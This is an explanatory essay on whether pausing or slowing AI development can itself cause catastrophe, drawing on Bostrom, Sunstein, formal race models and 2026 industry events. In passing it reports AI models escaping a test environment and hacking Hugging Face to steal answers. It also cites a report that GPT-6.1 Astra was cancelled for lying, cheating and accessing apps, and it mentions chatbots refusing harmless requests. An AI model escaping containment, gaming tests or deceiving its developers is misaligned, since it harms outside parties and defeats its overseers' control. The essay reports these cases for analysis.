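# Can too much caution about AI end in catastrophe?

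## What counts as being too cautious about AI?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete hard to build better ones. Many people who work on the technology think it could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and some of them want companies or governments to slow or stop its development. They often argue that going too fast could end in an irreversible catastrophe, while going too slowly would only cause delay. Critics answer that excessive caution could also lead to catastrophe, for instance if less careful people took over the work, or if only a police state could enforce a ban. Settling this dispute requires a definition of "excessive" caution.

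Overcaution is restraining AI more tightly, for longer or earlier than would be best, given what people could know at the time. Haste, the opposite error, is developing or deploying AI faster than people can handle its dangers.

Whether a decision was too cautious depends on what was known when it was made. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not made a mistake. Likewise, a government that halted AI for two years on good evidence of danger would not have been overcautious just because the danger later turned out to be imaginary. A company that releases a barely tested system has been hasty even if no harm follows. We therefore cannot identify either error from the outcome alone. Overcaution is especially hard to demonstrate because, if a pause passes without a disaster, the pause may have prevented one or there may have been none to prevent.

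What counts as "best" also depends on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes a person-affecting standard, which counts the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure, so on the person-affecting standard each year of delay does a lot of harm. On the impersonal standard, humanity's survival matters more than almost anything else, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes survival more likely. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about whether a thirty-year delay was too cautious, because they apply different standards.

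The kind of overcaution that matters for catastrophe is too much restraint on how capable AI systems become and how soon. People also call a chatbot too cautious when it refuses a harmless request, such as a question about killing weeds, but that is a product fault the maker can correct in the next version.

### The dangers that restraint is supposed to affect

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. A terrible war would not be one if the world recovered from it.

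An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A call centre that pays its staff for every call they finish will soon have staff who hang up on difficult callers, which the pay scheme rewards but the manager did not want. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed a similar case. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two of the company's models, while taking a test of their hacking skills, broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Nolan adds that misalignment may not show until a system has more autonomy or ability than it had when its developers checked it.

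Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone reliably beats the world champion, but it plays only chess. A superintelligence would beat the best humans by a similar margin at nearly all mental work, from designing drugs to running a company or persuading voters. The exact threshold is partly a matter of taste, and Bostrom does not set one because his arguments do not depend on it.

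Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. During this period, each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. A short takeoff would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake, so many arguments about caution depend on how long takeoff would last. Part of the process has already begun. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

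Delay affects state risks and step risks differently. A state risk accumulates with each year spent in a given condition, while a step risk comes from making a transition, however long one waits before making it. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have bypass surgery. The disease is a state risk because each day without the operation carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and those chances add up. The operation is a step risk because the patient may die during surgery whether it takes place this month or next year. Waiting always adds to the danger from the disease, but it reduces the danger from the operation only if a better surgeon or a safer method becomes available in the meantime.

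Living in a world with nuclear weapons is a state risk for humanity, and launching the first superintelligence would be a step risk. Bostrom grants that this is a simplification, since superintelligence might arrive through many small advances instead of a single launch. But the distinction shows that a delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer, and does so fast enough to make up for the risks humanity faces while it waits.

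### Three forms of restraint

Restraint can mean a pause, which stops work on making the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a limited time or indefinitely. It can also mean pacing, which deliberately slows the growth of those capabilities without stopping it. In either case, much depends on who exercises the restraint, and Bostrom distinguishes three cases.

**One developer holds back.** The leading company uses some of its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present capabilities, to take extra precautions. This requires no new law or inspectors. The delay is short because it stops making sense once a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to wait too. Bostrom judged in 2026 that nobody could say for certain which company was ahead, and that any lead amounted to a few months. In a small example reported by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam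 Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

**One government imposes a moratorium.** This binds every developer in the country and can last much longer, even too long. Bostrom thinks officials who stopped AI development for practical reasons would probably find it easier to restart than officials who owed their positions to a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence. A government could instead permit development once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal.

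**Many countries agree on a prohibition.** They would need some way to check on each other. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, although Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Much smaller agreements are possible. For example, the United States and China could both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors verified that the biggest AI data centres were idle.

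"A pause" can refer to very different policies. A company delaying a product for three months and a treaty outlawing a field of research have little in common except that both slow AI, and a decisive objection to the treaty may not apply to the company's delay. Some restraint is not deliberate. Bostrom mentions limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make layoffs harder. Governments may adopt these for other reasons, but the measures would probably still slow AI a little.

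### The dispute in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition put pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to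 pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

By September the heads of the companies had gone further. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. President Trump rejected a slowdown, calling the alarm "a hoax" and presenting AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told them they needed nobody's permission to slow down. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on internal controls and outside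 auditing that Amodei called only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December the six agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

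### Routes from caution to catastrophe

Most of Bostrom's 2026 paper is a model of when launching superintelligence would best serve people now alive. Near the end, he lists fourteen ways a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could have undesirable effects. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Most of them, such as a recession or a badly written regulation, would not be existential catastrophes in themselves but might lead to one. They fall fairly naturally into six routes to catastrophe.

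| Route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The lead passes to careless developers or authoritarian states | Development continues elsewhere, in secret or in the hands of less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states. |
| | An exemption for national security pushes AI work into the military, with less openness and a greater risk of coups. |
| | The push for a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder. |
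| Computing power accumulates unused (a "hardware overhang") | Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. |
| The pause is a waste, or the campaign for it backfires | The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and leaves people less willing to pause when it would help. |
| | Poorly designed rules add bureaucracy without reducing the real dangers. |
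| | Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave warning lose credibility. |
| | Some campaigners turn to extremism, and opinion becomes too polarised for careful policy. |
| | AI companies close ranks against the campaign, and safety researchers lose money and influence. |
| Other dangers build up during the delay | The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to unrelated threats that more advanced AI could have reduced. |
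| | A recession and lower hopes for the future make people more inclined to fight over what there is. |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny or war | The apparatus that enforces the pause moves the world in a totalitarian direction. |
| | Parties to an international agreement cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. |
| Advanced AI never comes | A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban, or authorities keep extending it. |

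Some of these placements are debatable. A country that cheats on a treaty through a covert programme may gain the lead as well as start a conflict, so that entry could equally go in the top row. Five of the fourteen can happen without a pause, because the pressure for one produces bad rules, fiercer competition between countries, discredited experts, extremism or a backlash from the industry. Strictly speaking, a campaign that restrains nobody is not overcaution, though it may still do harm by making better-judged restraint less likely later. Bostrom suggests that an unsuccessful call for a pause could also do some good by bringing more money into AI safety research as a more widely acceptable alternative.

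## Why is too much haste thought to differ in kind from too much caution?

Many people who want AI slowed would deny that any of these six routes makes too much caution as bad as too much haste. They argue that the two differ in kind because haste can do irreversible harm, while too much caution only causes delay. In its strongest form, this argument does not require AI to be very dangerous. People could still have nearly everything they were waiting for after even a long delay, but not after extinction, so a small chance of extinction would outweigh a large and certain delay.

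The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows the same contrast on a small scale. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that engineers at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets warned the day before launch that freezing weather made it too dangerous to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA launched, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. If NASA had waited and the engineers had been wrong, it would have lost some time but still had a shuttle to launch. Price, a philosopher, concludes from cases like this that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

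### The argument from a long future

Many defenders of the claim rely on arithmetic from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began with what looks like a case for hurrying, an estimate of what is lost by any delay in reaching the technology that would let humanity settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If the inhabitants were simulated minds on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then seem to do more good than almost any charity could.

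Bostrom then compares the delay with the time that remains. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions can realistically shift settlement by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts only one billion years, a thirty-year delay loses 0.000003% of it, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves, on average, 1% of that future, or ten million years. Because galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

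The same reasoning fits in a formula. Let *T* be the length of the future, *p* the chance of existential catastrophe and *d* the delay, and assume that each year of the future is equally valuable. The expected length of the future is then (1 − *p*)(*T* − *d*). A delay that lowers *p* by 0.01 breaks even when

*d* = 0.01*T* / (1 − *p* + 0.01).

With *T* at one billion years, the break-even delay is about 11 million years if the original risk was 10%, and about 20 million if it was 50%.

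The conclusion holds on the impersonal standard if that standard does not heavily discount lives in the far future. On the person-affecting standard, the risk of dying of old age during the wait also counts, as Bostrom recognized in 2003.

The argument also has a more important limit, which is that it ranks safety above speed without showing that delay is safe. By Bostrom's exchange rate, a thirty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by as little as one part in thirty million. But if the same delay raised existential risk by one percentage point, it would be as bad as losing ten million years. His advice to utilitarians is to minimise existential risk, which counts against a dangerous delay as much as against a dangerous launch. To conclude that too much haste differs in kind from too much caution, we also need the premise that delay itself adds little or no existential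 risk. *Astronomical Waste* does not argue for that premise.

### The argument that a delay can end

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes a simpler argument that does not involve galaxies. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and would cross a little later when the bridge came down.

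A government that has paused AI can lift the pause once it knows more, but nobody can undo the launch of a superintelligence that has escaped control. People who are unsure whether they are being too hasty or too cautious therefore have good reason to prefer caution, since they can correct that mistake later.

This argument also depends on unstated conditions. A delay is recoverable for humanity as a whole, but not for people who die during it. Whoever imposed the pause must also remain able and willing to lift it, and the world must not get much more dangerous in the meantime. The taxi story meets these conditions because nothing else happens during the five minutes. If a passenger had a burst appendix, the right answer would be less obvious.

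### Three readings of the claim

"Overcaution only costs time" could mean any of the following:

- **(a)** No path leads from overcaution to an existential catastrophe.
- **(b)** Such paths exist, but every one of them runs through another actor's haste. This is the reduction claim.
- **(c)** Such paths exist, and some involve nobody's hasty AI, but they are much less likely than a catastrophe caused by haste.

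A single plausible scenario would refute (a) if excessive restraint led to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and less restraint would probably have avoided that outcome. Because of the second condition, a nuclear war during a pause would count only if more advanced AI would have made the war less likely or less destructive.

A counterexample to (b) must be a case in which nobody builds dangerous AI. If a careless rival overtakes a careful company and loses control of its system, that counts against (a) but does not refute (b). Better candidates would be an engineered pandemic that more advanced AI could have stopped, or a world authority that enforces an AI ban and never gives up its powers.

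No single example can refute (c), because it compares probabilities. Refuting it would take evidence that realistic kinds of overcaution add about as much existential risk as haste does. Suppose a ten-year pause added 0.2 percentage points of risk a year through all routes combined. It would do more harm than good unless people used the time to lower the risk from AI by more than two points. Defenders of (c) also accept that both errors can end in existential catastrophe, so they have given up the literal difference in kind. The difference in degree may still be enormous, and a good reason to lean towards caution. But someone has to estimate it, and the estimate could support a company's three-month delay and count against a worldwide ban.

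### The objection that precaution undermines itself

Long before the present dispute over AI, lawyers and philosophers had a similar argument about the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The principle is roughly that governments should act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticized the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He did not object to weak versions, which hold only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing.

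Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected that this principle leads "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible serious harm, so the principle forbids them all. Precautions can withhold benefits, as when a slow drug regulator keeps good medicines from patients along with bad ones. They can also replace one risk with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a costly limit on arsenic in tap water may lead people to use private wells that contain more of it.

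Overcaution would lead to catastrophe mostly in these two ways. If AI could have prevented a pandemic, a delay withholds a benefit. If a pause hands the lead to a careless developer, it replaces one risk with another. Sunstein thought people overlook such effects partly because they mind losses more than missed gains, and partly because they wrongly assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. The equivalent mistake about AI would be to assume that waiting is safe because superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

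*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises a more abstract form of the objection, which the philosopher Neil Manson made in 2002. Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. His "catastrophe principle" is the version that combines a catastrophic harm with the weakest possible evidence, that for all anyone knows the harm could happen. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of hell is too terrible to risk. The standard reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, for all anyone knows, the precaution will itself cause a catastrophe. A principle that forbids superintelligence because it could possibly cause extinction would therefore also forbid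 banning it, because a ban could possibly lead to an everlasting police state.

The maximin rule, which is more formal, has the same problem. It says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of both launching superintelligence and waiting is extinction, the rule gives no reason to prefer either. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's attempt to limit maximin to cases where it makes sense. Gardiner requires, among other things, that the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little. Waiting for the drawbridge meets both conditions. Critics answer that everyone would take precautions in such a case, and that real policies usually involve hard trade-offs.

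### What a threshold of plausibility demands

Defenders of precaution commonly reply that the principle should apply only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility. This answers Manson's example, because a merely conceivable catastrophe would no longer count. But Sunstein's objection remains, because he had already assumed a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility and still found serious dangers on both sides. Steel points out more generally that if the harm a precaution might do also passes the threshold, the principle recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it.

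The threshold therefore supports the case for restraining AI only if the dangers of haste pass it and those of overcaution do not. People who warn about overcaution also have to do more than describe a frightening possibility.

| Route | What those who warn of it need to show |
|---|---|
| The lead passes to careless developers or authoritarian states | A rival could catch up during the delay and would handle the technology worse. |
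| Computing power accumulates unused | The stored-up power would cause a sudden advance, and this would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced. |
| The pause is a waste, or the campaign for it backfires | Researchers would learn little in the time gained, and useful restraint would become harder later. |
| Other dangers build up during the delay | The background risk is large enough to matter, and advanced AI would reduce it. |
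| Enforcement leads to tyranny or war | Inspectors could not do the job with limited powers, or countries would fight over compliance, and the damage would be permanent. |
| Advanced AI never comes | A temporary halt could easily become permanent, and humanity would lose most of its prospects as a result. |

It is hard to decide how much evidence of a threat there must be before the precautionary principle applies. Turner and Hartzell observe that if the threshold is very low, almost anything counts as a threat, and if it is high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. Under Price's rule, the threshold should fall as the possible damage grows. He uses the rule against people who dismiss extinction from AI, but by the same logic it would be unfair to accept a plausible story about extinction and demand firm evidence that overcaution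 could lead to permanent tyranny.

The answer also depends on what we count as a single decision. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that one slightly better AI model adds very little to the chance of extinction, so the precautionary principle would probably permit its development. The whole series of models might add enough to justify stopping. The principle does not specify whether to assess each model separately or the series as a whole. Delay raises the same difficulty. Extending a pause by six months adds little to the danger of nuclear war, but sixty extensions would lengthen the pause by thirty years, and the added danger over that time could be considerable.

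Steel thinks the best answer to Sunstein is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, though he says its defenders have left it too vague. For AI, proportionality would at least mean asking whether a milder measure could achieve most of the safety of a ban while creating less danger.

### The case for precaution about AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He says the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Under such uncertainty, he argues, ordinary decision theory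 favours precaution, and it may be better to find a cure for cancer "a bit later" and use the time to learn to control the risks.

Bengio's position is much more modest than the one Sunstein attacked. He wants to weigh the good and bad effects of each choice, and he admits that slowing down could have bad ones. He calls competition with China a "tragic dilemma", because advanced AI might help autocrats stay in power or even establish an autocratic world government. He answers that uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for every country whatever its political system, so rivals have a reason to cooperate on safety. He also says that humanity could refrain from dangerous experiments if it had solved the coordination problem perfectly, which it has not. His reason for cooperating may well be right, but it does not show what a careful country should do if the others refuse.

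Häggström gives more weight to the burden of proof. He puts the present risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages, and says that developers should have to show convincingly that a system is safe before releasing it. He relies very little on Bostrom's vast numbers of future people. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes makes him uneasy, and he considers the distant future an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

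Häggström accepts that some risk is tolerable, and borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström does not give his, but warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

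Price suggests a far stricter limit. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The 2% risk that Aaronson accepts is 200,000 times higher, partly because he considers the many other things that could wipe out humanity and that AI might help to prevent. Price's comparison with air travel leaves those dangers out.

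## Does a careful developer who holds back hand the lead to a careless one?

When one AI company slows down, its competitors can carry on. People in the industry often give this as their reason for not slowing down. Besides losing sales, they worry that if restraint is voluntary, the most careful companies will hold back first and leave less careful ones in the lead.

Suppose four companies are about equally advanced, and each is considering a training run that could produce a system nobody can control. One company thinks the danger is unacceptable and stops. Another stops a few months later, when its tests go badly. A third hesitates and falls behind. The last one carries on, because it thinks the danger is imaginary or because it badly wants the rewards. A year later it has the most capable AI in the world, and everyone's safety depends on its precautions.

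This can happen even if all four companies are equally responsible. If they merely disagree about how dangerous the run is, the company with the lowest estimate will go furthest, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

Restraint does harm in this way only if rivals are actually less careful and close enough to catch up during the delay, and only if it matters who is in front. Who is in front would matter much less if the leader was going to waste its lead anyway, or if the company in second place could cause the same catastrophe.

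Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the difference in carefulness. Let *w* be a careful company's chance of arriving first if it races, and *w′* its chance if it holds back. Let *c* be the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe if it races, *c′* the lower chance if it takes its time, and *r* the chance that a rival's AI does. If only the first arrival matters, holding back lowers the total risk as long as

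*w′*(*r* − *c′*) > *w*(*r* − *c*).

Suppose a company's risk of causing a catastrophe is 10% if it doesn't hold back (*c*) and 5% if it does (*c′*), and its chance of arriving first without holding back (*w*) is 50%. If the rival's risk is 20%, the company's chance of arriving first can fall to 33% before holding back increases the overall risk. If the rival's risk is 50%, that chance can fall only to 44%. If the rival's risk is also 10%, holding back cannot increase the overall risk, however far behind the company falls.

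This calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race, each company's precautions depend partly on what it expects the others to do.

### How competition wears away safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

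A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is small, the teams differ little in skill, so one that skimps on safety can easily overtake the rest.

The model's prediction is the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against that, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

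*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions.

Information usually makes things worse. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

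A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all skills are public, the strongest team can see how close its nearest rival is, and it takes only as much care as its advantage allows. With *e* = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

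This is quite different from the story of the four companies. In the model, when teams know their own skill, the most skilled team always wins, and the winner is dangerous because competition has made it lower its standards. The model is therefore better evidence against racing than against holding back.

The same set-up also shows what happens if one team refuses to cut safety to compete, a case Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse. Suppose two teams know nothing about either's skill, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. In equilibrium both choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to total safety and its rival stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to 44%, because the rival usually wins. But the rival's best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take such large risks to win. The risk then drops to 12%. The careful team wins a third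 of the time instead of half, but does better on average because its wins no longer end in disaster.

But the careful team could then do even better by quietly cutting its own precautions, so its promise has to be binding and the rival has to believe it.

### Whether rivals slow down too

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, they found that when one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. They also found that when the industry's resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into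 speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. If there are only a few competitors, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates how much rivals would slow down if one company did. In its scenario, three companies each devote half their computing power to making AI more capable. They get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one company adopted that slower pace, the other two would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. The company that slowed down would give up the race for only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring.

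Each rival still wants the commercial prize for leading, so none of them slows further. Gan calculates that a racing company will accept a month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a fall of 0.25 points would be enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and only half a point arises because each company ignores part of the danger it creates for the others.

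Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies would race as hard as the scenario assumes. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still helps, but it cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rivals' response also depends on the value of the prize. With three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly three times, so a small change in the prize's value can change whether the rivals slow down or speed up.

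All three companies in this model also spend the same share of their computing power on safety, so the model doesn't include a careless rival. But a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's precautions matter. If every advanced developer could cause a catastrophe, a careful company that finished first would still have to use its lead to help or restrain the others to make the world safe.

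In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. People often describe the AI race this way, as Axios did in its report on the employees' petition, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Racing to Ruin* that the description fits only when the danger is fairly low. In their model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each compares the growth in its profits with the risk of a disaster that would end those profits. If further work would raise its future profits by 10% a year, a firm keeps going while the risk is below about 10% a year. Above that level, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

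If each firm can see at once what the other does, neither goes past a 10% risk each year. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and have no reason to continue alone. The rival therefore stops too, although both stop late by most people's standards. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in total, and the firms accept far more because they count only their own profits.

The result changes if a firm cannot quickly tell whether its rival has stopped, or suspects that the rival never will. Fudenberg and Koh include a "crazy type" that never stops, much like the careless developer in the argument against restraint. If two sensible firms each think the other is likely enough to be this type, that belief can make both race until disaster strikes, and people then cite the race as evidence that developers are reckless.

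In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. If the leader pauses, a rival can catch up without adding to the danger, which grows only when a firm moves past the point the leader had reached. When the risk of disaster is high enough, firms can sustain this pacing without government involvement, but they cannot sustain all-out racing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide progress from each other until they release it.

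There is a little experimental evidence that people copy restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned the player more, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. After an opponent's unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after a safe one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was weaker.

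A company that slows down might therefore calm its rivals but be tempted to take risks itself once it is behind. The study is only suggestive about AI, because the researchers looked for these patterns after the data had failed to support their main predictions, and because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### How close and how careful the companies are

Bostrom judges that any lead amounts to a few months, which suggests that rivals could easily overtake a company that stopped for half a year. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI "at its own game". A front-runner with a lead of a few months has some time to spend on safety, but not much.

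It is harder to say which companies are careless. After its models hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make the training environment more secure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced the pause in August, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

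This could mean that OpenAI was the more careful company, since it stopped, or the less careful one, since its models had escaped. Anthropic did not immediately pause as well. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he proposed rules for AI companies across the democracies and coordination with China. The step he promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's.

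Karpf gives Amodei some credit for sincerity, more than he gives Altman or Musk, but does not think anyone should rely on it. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that evaluators without government backing could stay independent of a company that might later hire them at several times their salary. If he is right, a company's caution depends on what its leaders currently want, which may change as competition gets fiercer.

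The written policies leave room for such a change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capabilities are "Critical". An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, which don't need the agreement of any competitor or regulator.

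Some AI company leaders have said publicly that their restraint depends on what their rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. This condition protects a careful company from losing its place to a careless one. But if every company sets the same condition, one company that refuses to pause can free all the others to continue.

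### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety tests. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month, after slowing the release to add safety testing. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

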